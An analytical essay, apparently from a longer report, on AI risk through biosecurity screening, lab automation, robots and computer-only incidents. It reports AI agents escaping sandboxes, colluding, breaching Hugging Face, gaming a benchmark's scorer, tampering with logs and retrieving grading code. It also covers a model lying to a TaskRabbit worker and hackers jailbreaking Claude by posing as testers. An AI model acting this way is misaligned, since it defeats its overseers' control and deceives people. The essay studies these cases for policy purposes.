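The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a dangerous result requires expert judgment. The trial cannot settle that because its virus was harmless. But even a real barrier can be a weak safeguard. Luca Righetti, another senior author on the trial, argues that the success of any novices deserves attention. Across both groups, nine of 153 completed the core tasks. If 20 people with the same chance of success each tried independently, with access to a stocked laboratory, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%.

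Inexperience is also a poor target for control in terms of visibility and durability. A person practicing basic techniques looks like any other student, and nobody can take a skill away once someone has learned it. Restricting such training would mostly affect people who want to become nurses, brewers and biologists.

### How the label changes the remedy

The DNA task shows that the choice of safeguard depends on how researchers classify a failure. In the original count, participants who ended up with the wrong product had usually requested the right materials, so the failure looked physical. That would be a reason to rely on novices' inexperience and guard laboratories. In the transcripts, the same failure looked informational because the participants had received false advice, which might suggest filtering what models learn. But the participants had the full sequences of the available pieces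 and the intended product. The models needed some general knowledge of methods, but mostly they failed to work out an answer from the available information. That makes the failure largely cognitive, and the model ability to monitor would be sequence analysis.

A test of experimental planning from the company Gamow Labs is similarly ambiguous. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to each of 20 points where the scientists had to choose what to do next. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. Filtering out some other subject would not have changed this result, and adding more documents might not have helped. Yet a hint is itself information,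 and an expert could supply one where a novice could not, which is one reason to expect AI to help trained people more. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might have a better chance of benefiting than novices.

A better way to label the bottleneck is to supply what novices lack and see whether the outcome changes. Researchers could randomly assign novices to receive a correct plan, a skilled technician to carry out whatever plan they had, both, or neither. Suppose 10% succeeded with neither, 20% with the plan alone, 20% with the technician alone, and 80% with both. The plan would then raise the success rate by 10 percentage points without a technician and by 60 with one. No single label would describe the bottleneck, because the value of each kind of help would depend on whether the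 novice had the other.

If real results looked like this, limits on AI advice would matter most against people who already have laboratory skills, who are not included in trials of novices. Limits on physical means would matter most once good advice was easy to get, so improvements in models' cognitive abilities would make checks on materials, such as screening DNA orders, more important.

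## The record of physical checkpoints and machines

Better AI advice makes checks on materials more important, but those checks still have to work. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* starts with cognition partly because it assumes that people can monitor and control physical capabilities fairly easily. The best-documented test of this assumption is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back, so the company is a checkpoint where the sequence can be screened before it becomes a physical molecule.

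### How suppliers check an order

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that DNA-making technology could be misused. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

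Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most suppliers' software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a virus.

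Gammack calls gene synthesis screening "largely an honor system." Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and follow its common protocol, but compliance is voluntary. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win business from those that don't. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that several screening programs are free, which suggests that the main costs are staff time and lost sales.

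This explains why suppliers have asked for regulation. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial interest, since a rule for everyone would remove their rivals' cost advantage. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the policy's risks.

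Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that those companies catch 90% of dangerous orders. A dishonest buyer who picked a supplier at random would be refused 72% of the time. But if suppliers shared no information and made independent decisions, at least one of five would fill the order 81% of the time. If they reported every refusal to the police, the first order would lead to a report 72% of the time, so screening at this level of coverage would be better at detecting dishonest buyers than at stopping them.

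### From resemblance to function

Comparing DNA orders with a list of known dangerous sequences can miss new designs, because a sequence may be dangerous without closely resembling anything on the list. Judging sequences by their function would cover new designs, but someone has to predict what each sequence does.

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested this weakness on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The study did not establish whether those designs would cause harm, and screening companies released fixes before the paper came out. It is encouraging that suppliers can respond so quickly to a friendly warning. The result also means that the strength of this physical checkpoint depends partly on cognition, since better AI can help both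 those who disguise sequences and those who look for them.

American guidance has been moving toward screening sequences by their function for several years. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the federal health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the 2010 guidance covered only sequences unique to regulated pathogens and toxins. The revised guidance recommended covering every sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, as soon as that was practical. In the table, a nucleotide is one letter of a DNA or RNA sequence.

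| US document | Length screened, in nucleotides | Who had to comply | Machines that make DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | 200 | Nobody | Not covered |
| 2023 guidance | 50 | Nobody | Advice for makers |
| 2024 framework | 200, with changes due in October 2026 | Recipients of federal funding | Rules on sales |
| 2026 policy | 50 | Recipients of federal funding | Must refuse unapproved jobs |

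The 2024 framework was due to switch to screening by function on October 13, 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 that the government had not issued the promised guidance for making the new standard workable. It is also doubtful that the switch bound anyone. Epstein and colleagues report that an executive order had canceled the screening requirement in 2025, and the White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the switch was due. There is therefore hardly any record yet of how well mandatory screening by function works.

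### The American rules of November 2026

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers instead of relying on the suppliers' own assurances.

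Violators of the new US rules on synthetic DNA can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives a phase-in period of 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress.

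However, the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) welcomed the policy but criticized this limit and the 50-nucleotide minimum, because no supplier can see what a customer has bought elsewhere. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only within the United States, and that people can alter organisms without making DNA from scratch. Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money for its new duties, and Esvelt expects a lot of extra work for the staff who oversee biosafety at research institutions.

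A future administration could also revise the policy, as happened with the previous policy. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties, apart from a program that covers only certain pathogens and toxins. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would go further, S. 3741, on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers and set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and apply the result to every supplier, whoever the buyer is.

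Twenty-four years after the poliovirus experiment, the United States still has no federal law requiring all suppliers to screen orders. Suppliers worked out how to do this long ago, but getting every supplier to do it has been slow.

### Machines and parcels that escape notice

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the buyer's laboratory, so no outside supplier handles the order. Under the new policy, these machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This limits permissions, as a spending cap does, but the limit is built into a physical object.

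The requirement applies to new machines. Gronvall worries about the many synthesizers already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them. A machine is easier to recall than a downloaded model because it is a single object sold to a known customer. Monrad and colleagues consider securing the existing machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

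Dangerous materials and facilities can also be hard to detect. Tubes of dangerous and harmless DNA look the same, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocol for identifying it. For years the Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and other countries. Unlicensed laboratories have operated inside the United States until someone found them by accident. Energy use can reveal equipment, but only if someone checks the records and knows how much use is normal.

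### Laboratories that run by instruction

Automation makes physical capability available to people and programs that own no equipment. In a cloud laboratory, robots run experiments with little human participation, and customers can send instructions over the internet. The owner can check identities, log every experiment and close an account in seconds, which makes a cloud laboratory easier to monitor than a private one. However, an AI system can use the same connection to run physical experiments.

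OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried such a connection with GPT-5. According to Hindustan Times, the model's experiments tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients for making a standard protein, over six rounds. The cost per gram fell 40%, from $698 to $422. Those costs covered only the ingredients, not the robots or staff, and people still had to keep the laboratory running.

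Luuk's argument about slow experiments still applies to each round, but large batches reduce the need for good ideas. Running 36,000 tests over six rounds means about 6,000 per round. If only one idea in a thousand works, a system that picks ideas at random has more than a 99% chance of at least one success in 6,000 independent tries. Choosing ideas brilliantly would barely improve that chance. For problems like this one, limiting access to the laboratory would do more than limiting the model's intelligence. Random choice would fail, however, if only one idea in a billion worked or if each idea needed its own month of work.

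The opposite case is a discovery that began on computers and then had to wait for laboratory work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. That is almost 20,000 agent-hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. In early October, nobody yet knew what the system did. CNN (October 2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, also reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right,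 the 21-hour figure leaves out some of the human thinking behind the result. The delay afterward is easier to interpret, because researchers can find a set of genes in a database without learning what it does in a cell.

Governments have begun to treat automated laboratories as a strategic technology. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed rules on American investment in certain foreign companies, and National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* lists robotics and software for automated experiments, laboratory automation and cloud laboratories among the prohibited technologies. The public could comment until December 7. The rules might slow the construction of foreign laboratories that need American money, but they would not check what customers ask existing laboratories to make.

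### Robots and the models that drive them

Robots used to do only what engineers had programmed for each particular machine, so an inspector who knew the machine and its program knew roughly what it could do. General models are changing that. Google DeepMind (November 2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, where the parts are familiar and the lighting is good. If 96% is the success rate for each part, and errors are independent, the robot would handle 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time.

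General-purpose language models, which developers did not build for robots, can now control a simulated humanoid. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) tested such models on ten tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Success might be lower with real robots, which can break when they fall. But the result weakens the idea that developers can increase a model's cognitive ability without increasing its physical skill, because some of that skill seems to come with general ability.

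An inspector would also have to look at a robot's software, because the owner can make the robot much more capable overnight by installing new software. Robots are visible and somebody has to sell them, so a register would show how many there are and who has them, but its record of what they can do would soon be out of date.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are among the most visible machines, and governments have long experience of agreeing to limit them, but they discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing to start developing international rules. They reached that agreement on November 21, 2026, at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.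 The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. The command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). That is more than a year before the experts' deadline in Geneva.

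Part of the difficulty is that inspectors cannot tell by looking at a machine whether it is autonomous. A drone that a pilot steers by radio can look the same as one that chooses its own targets, and a software change may turn one into the other. Inspectors would need to examine the program, which no military is keen to show its rivals. The larger obstacle is that powerful governments want these weapons. They could monitor their own drones quite easily, so the 13 years are evidence that restricting a physical capability can be politically hard, not that it is technically hard.

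### People who do the physical work

An AI system without a robot can ask a person to do physical tasks for it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. With a researcher operating the browser, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This task wasn't physical, but the model could have arranged a delivery in the same way.

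In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model could not carry anything, so it emailed requests for physical work to Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, whose staff restocked the shelves. This arrangement worked well enough, but the model showed poor judgment. Customers talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. The model's lack of a body was not the limiting factor, although Andon Labs had agreed to help and nobody had a reason to refuse.

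Clear cases of AI persuading someone to do physical harm are harder to find. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had described the plan to a chatbot on the companion app Replika, and its replies were encouraging. But the plan and the crossbow were Chail's own, so the chatbot encouraged a willing person rather than recruiting an unwilling one.

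Companies can also supply physical labor. Contract research organizations run experiments for clients, and Monrad and colleagues plan to work on security at these companies and at automated laboratories. Hired people have one advantage over robots as a checkpoint because they can become suspicious, refuse and call the police. That helps only if they can see enough of the plan to suspect it, and someone who delivers one parcel usually can't.

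### Rare materials and common goods

Physical control works best when a route to harm depends on a rare material with few suppliers and few legitimate buyers. Enriched uranium is the standard example. Advanced AI chips also come from very few companies, but restricted users have been able to get around export controls by using the chips in rented data centers. Synthetic DNA is only partly suited to this kind of control. It comes from specialized companies that already keep customer records, but there are enough of them for a buyer to shop around, and thousands of laboratories need it every week.

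Ordinary goods are much harder to screen. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of honest purchases. For a material with 1,000 purchases a year, that would mean ten false alarms, which one investigator could look into properly. For a common chemical with ten million purchases, it would mean 100,000. Investigators would soon start approving cases without reading them, and honest buyers would resent the delay. The same problem applies to pipettes, small drones and used laboratory equipment, which are easy to see but have so many harmless uses that seeing them reveals little.

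The premise that physical capabilities are fairly easy to control therefore holds for some materials but not for most equipment. A route to harm that needs even one rare material can still be easy to block, as long as nobody finds a common substitute. This is why new ways of making DNA matter so much. Monrad and colleagues write that, because of recent techniques, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and they accept that they may one day have to make screening a lower priority.

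### Layers for different attackers

If no single checkpoint is reliable, the obvious answer is to use several. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) recommends this and proposes nine safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and better ways of tracing an attack to its source. Two more are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. Only one, expanded screening of products and customers, is mainly about controlling materials.

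ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) says the plan covers very large attacks, with a threshold of roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Steph Guerra, the lead author, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step in a long process, and that attackers face technical, practical and motivational barriers throughout. Her team also found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and fairly trivial, which is a reason not to rely entirely on model safeguards.

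The benefit of multiple layers depends on how skilled the attackers are. Suppose that each of three layers stops half of all attackers. If the layers fail independently, only 12.5% of attackers get past all three. Now suppose that half of the attackers are skilled and pass any layer 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and pass 10% of the time. Each layer on its own would still stop half of all attackers, but 36.5% get past all three, and nearly all of those are skilled. More layers of the same sort would mostly stop people whom the first layers had already stopped.

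Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarizes RAND's main findings that checks on materials and information might stop an individual with few resources, but may not work against a state or a well-funded group, which has to be deterred. Pooling information could help with attackers between these extremes. A question to an AI model, a DNA order and an equipment purchase may each look harmless to the company that receives it, and become worrying only when someone sees all three together.

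Pooling would also collect a great deal of information about scientists who have done nothing wrong. Restricting data may slow research too. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND wants to protect some of the biological tools and datasets behind recent medical advances. Guerra proposes tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. This requires identifying who is legitimate, and Gammack says that DNA suppliers still decide this partly by subjective judgment.

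Time may be the biggest weakness of the plan. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest safeguards would take more than four years to build, and RAND warns that several would lose effectiveness if the United States acted alone. Even the new DNA rules, which use existing software and apply only to one country's grant recipients, will take almost a year to come fully into force.

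## Incidents and discoveries in which AI needed no body

Checks on DNA orders and laboratory equipment do not prevent harm done entirely through computers. Luuk accepts such harm as an exception to the argument about slow experiments. Events of the past 15 months show how much AI can do through computers alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. In the second half of 2026, AI systems made mathematical discoveries, including some that weakened the cryptography protecting the internet.

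### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, when the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then parts of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the activity.

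Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings for July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, but found a channel to communicate through. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

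The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a system will do something merely because it could, but these agents did attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

The attack required cognition, digital access and knowledge of software. The agents operated no robots, bought no materials and hired nobody. OpenAI could hardly have filtered knowledge of software out of models whose hacking skills it wanted to measure.

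This counts against the view that access is easy to restrict. Permissions have the advantage of being written down in advance, and OpenAI had decided beforehand that these agents should have no internet connection and no contact with each other. But a flaw in the surrounding software works like an unwritten permission, so an auditor who read only the official list of permissions would have concluded that the agents were isolated.

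The number of agents made the flaw more dangerous. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. One discovery can free all of them if they share a message board, whereas only one or two are likely to escape if they cannot communicate.

### Whether OpenAI's isolation was unusually weak

A defender of access controls could reply that the isolation was poor, so its failure reveals little about good isolation. The published accounts partly support this. OpenAI acknowledges that the models exploited vulnerabilities in infrastructure the sandboxes shared, so the sandboxes were not fully separate. OpenAI's technical report also lists improved network protections, tighter confinement of running programs, regular automated security tests, and better monitoring and alerts. These precautions are fairly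 ordinary, and the need to strengthen them suggests the original isolation fell well short of what was possible.

The response was also slow. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered actions over the campaign's roughly four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. That is too fast for a person to approve each action, but the campaign lasted long enough for people to intervene. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

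Access controls eventually worked. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team noticed the strange activity, and that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped it on Hugging Face's systems. AI cognition helped the defenders as well as the attackers, so a general limit on it might have weakened both.

Still, it is only partly reassuring that the isolation was weak. OpenAI had built the models, was testing them specifically for hacking, and had more reason than almost anyone to expect an escape. A hospital that gives an agent a login to its records probably has weaker defenses. The problem also continued after Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Three days later, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account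 quoted in thezvi's *AI #195* (November 2026).

Least privilege remains good advice, but the break-in shows that it takes more than a short list of permissions. Someone has to keep testing whether the system can do things not on the list, and the tester needs to be about as good at finding flaws as the system is. Restricting access therefore takes more work as the system's cognitive capabilities grow.

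A weaker model might not have escaped. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as highly capable, which suggests that cognition made a difference, but several models took part at once. Running weaker models in the same sandboxes for the same time would be a better test.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the second case, people directed the AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed on its service in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. The group succeeded against only a few of its targets.

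People made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from looking around to attacking, or to decide which stolen data to keep. Claude did most of the work in between. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results.

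If AI does 80% to 90% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided that human labor was the constraint. A state already has skilled hackers, so a less capable model would probably not have prevented the campaign, but it might have limited the group to attacking three to six organizations instead of 30.

Filtering would have done less, because the group relied largely on widely available hacking tools that many security professionals know how to use. Claude had learned to refuse harmful requests, but the hackers got around this by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defenses. Each task may well have looked legitimate by itself. A security firm gives many of the same instructions, but with the permission of the computers' owner.

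The hackers used Claude through accounts on Anthropic's service, so the company could see the pattern of their requests. It investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, and warned affected organizations. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and the victims would have had to notice the intrusions themselves.

The monitoring worked, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It also depended on the hackers choosing a provider that looked for misuse, which hackers have less reason to do as open-weight models improve.

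### New knowledge from reasoning alone

In both of those cases, AI systems mostly applied kinds of knowledge that people already had. In October 2026, OpenAI's system produced new knowledge by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which computer scientists had based many results about which problems are hard, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

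The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The solver must determine whether any set of choices meets every condition. Trying every possibility takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods were known, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number *c* above zero. The refutation gives a method in which the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than *n*.

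The practical effect could be small even though the theoretical one is large. Suppose one method solves a puzzle with *n* choices in 2ⁿ steps, and another has an exponent of 10√*n* instead of *n*. With 100 choices, both take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. With 10,000 choices, the second takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far fewer but still too many to carry out.

Developers could not have removed the refutation from the training data, because it was not there. If anything, the model would have learned from the data that the hypothesis was probably true. Filtering out the published mathematics that the proof builds on might have prevented the discovery, but it would have made the model much less useful to mathematicians and programmers. The case illustrates Bostrom's worry that a system could infer what its developers had withheld, although here the developers did not have the answer either.

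The discovery also spread quickly. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Finding the first proof took exceptional reasoning, but finding another apparently took much less once people knew one existed.

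### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve, so a better method for solving them can be dangerous. Many organizations are moving to "post-quantum" cryptography, which should resist attacks using future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

AI made several advances against cryptography in 2026, and the response to each depended on whether the system was already in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. The attack made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration as a US standard the next day. Publishing the weakness did little harm because HAWK was still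 only a candidate.

On November 30, Anthropic published a new theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. According to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, the attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and it would be slower than existing attacks. Anthropic had first shown drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that some people complained this secrecy had caused needless panic.

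In a separate and more serious case, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 5 that each company had discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on today, while testing models it had not released. The flaws leave the US post-quantum standards untouched, and the companies see no immediate danger to the public. The companies had reported them to the government. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

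These measures restrict information and access after cognition has produced the discovery, so they work only until another person or system makes the same discovery.

### The request for a pause

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, also tried to slow AI cryptography research. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave this work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

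Accounts of what happened next conflict. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the research, Google since November and Anthropic since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, interprets the joint statement as confirming that tests were continuing. All three accounts could be true if the companies stopped most of the research but let a few people carry on. Reporters with good sources could not tell whether three of the world's best-known companies were working on a particular kind of mathematics, and detecting such work at a secretive foreign laboratory would be much harder.

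The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to The Block. People doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies might need security clearances, the agency might see important findings first, and commercial models might have to be worse at finding weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The last rule would be an unusually narrow limit on cognition, and it could be hard to impose without also making models worse at mathematics or at checking software for flaws.

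The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that secrecy and delay will work. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, but the evidence supports her. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, as they had with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

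If five other groups each had an independent 30% chance of finding the same weakness within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 83%. The real chance may be lower for now, because few groups have enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. Limits on chips might therefore delay a rival that had to repeat the discovery, but not one that stole the method.

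A delay could still be valuable because it gives defenders time to upgrade. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Once an organization has moved, its new messages are safe from these weaknesses even if attackers learn of them, but an attacker could still read old messages recorded before the move. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, US agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI capabilities eventually, so they want companies to upgrade before then.

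Secrecy has drawbacks for the people it is supposed to protect. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he has to make security decisions based on "whisper networks," according to The Block. Stopping the research would also have drawbacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that this is about the best time for AI to have become good at breaking codes, because organizations are still choosing their new cryptography and can avoid a method that turns out to be weak.

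### What each capability contributed

The table compares the three cases. Physical means has the meaning used throughout, so it leaves out the computers on which the models ran.

| Case | Cognition | Knowledge | Digital access | Physical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents found and shared ways around the controls | General knowledge of software | Officially isolated, but gained internet access | None |
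| Espionage campaign | AI did 80–90% of the work, and people made the main decisions | Mostly common among professionals | Accounts with Anthropic, hacking tools and the victims' networks | None |
| Mathematical and cryptographic discoveries | AI did most of the reasoning | Started from published mathematics and produced new results | Little needed for discovery, but needed for an attack | None |

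All three cases required a lot of cognition, which supports making it a priority for monitoring. However, digital access is nearly as common in the table, and causing harm would require it in every case. The discoveries needed little access, but they have not harmed anyone so far, and a person who wanted to use one to read a company's messages would first have to obtain the messages.

The empty last column is much weaker evidence, because these cases were chosen as ones in which AI needed no body. A list of biological weapons attacks would have an entry in that column for every attack. The cases show that serious routes to harm can bypass physical checkpoints, but not what share of all routes do.

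Most of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. Anthropic is the main source on the espionage campaign, and it has an interest in describing its own monitoring as effective. The break-in has more sources, but they are not entirely independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account. The METR and Redwood investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact their report. According to the copy in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

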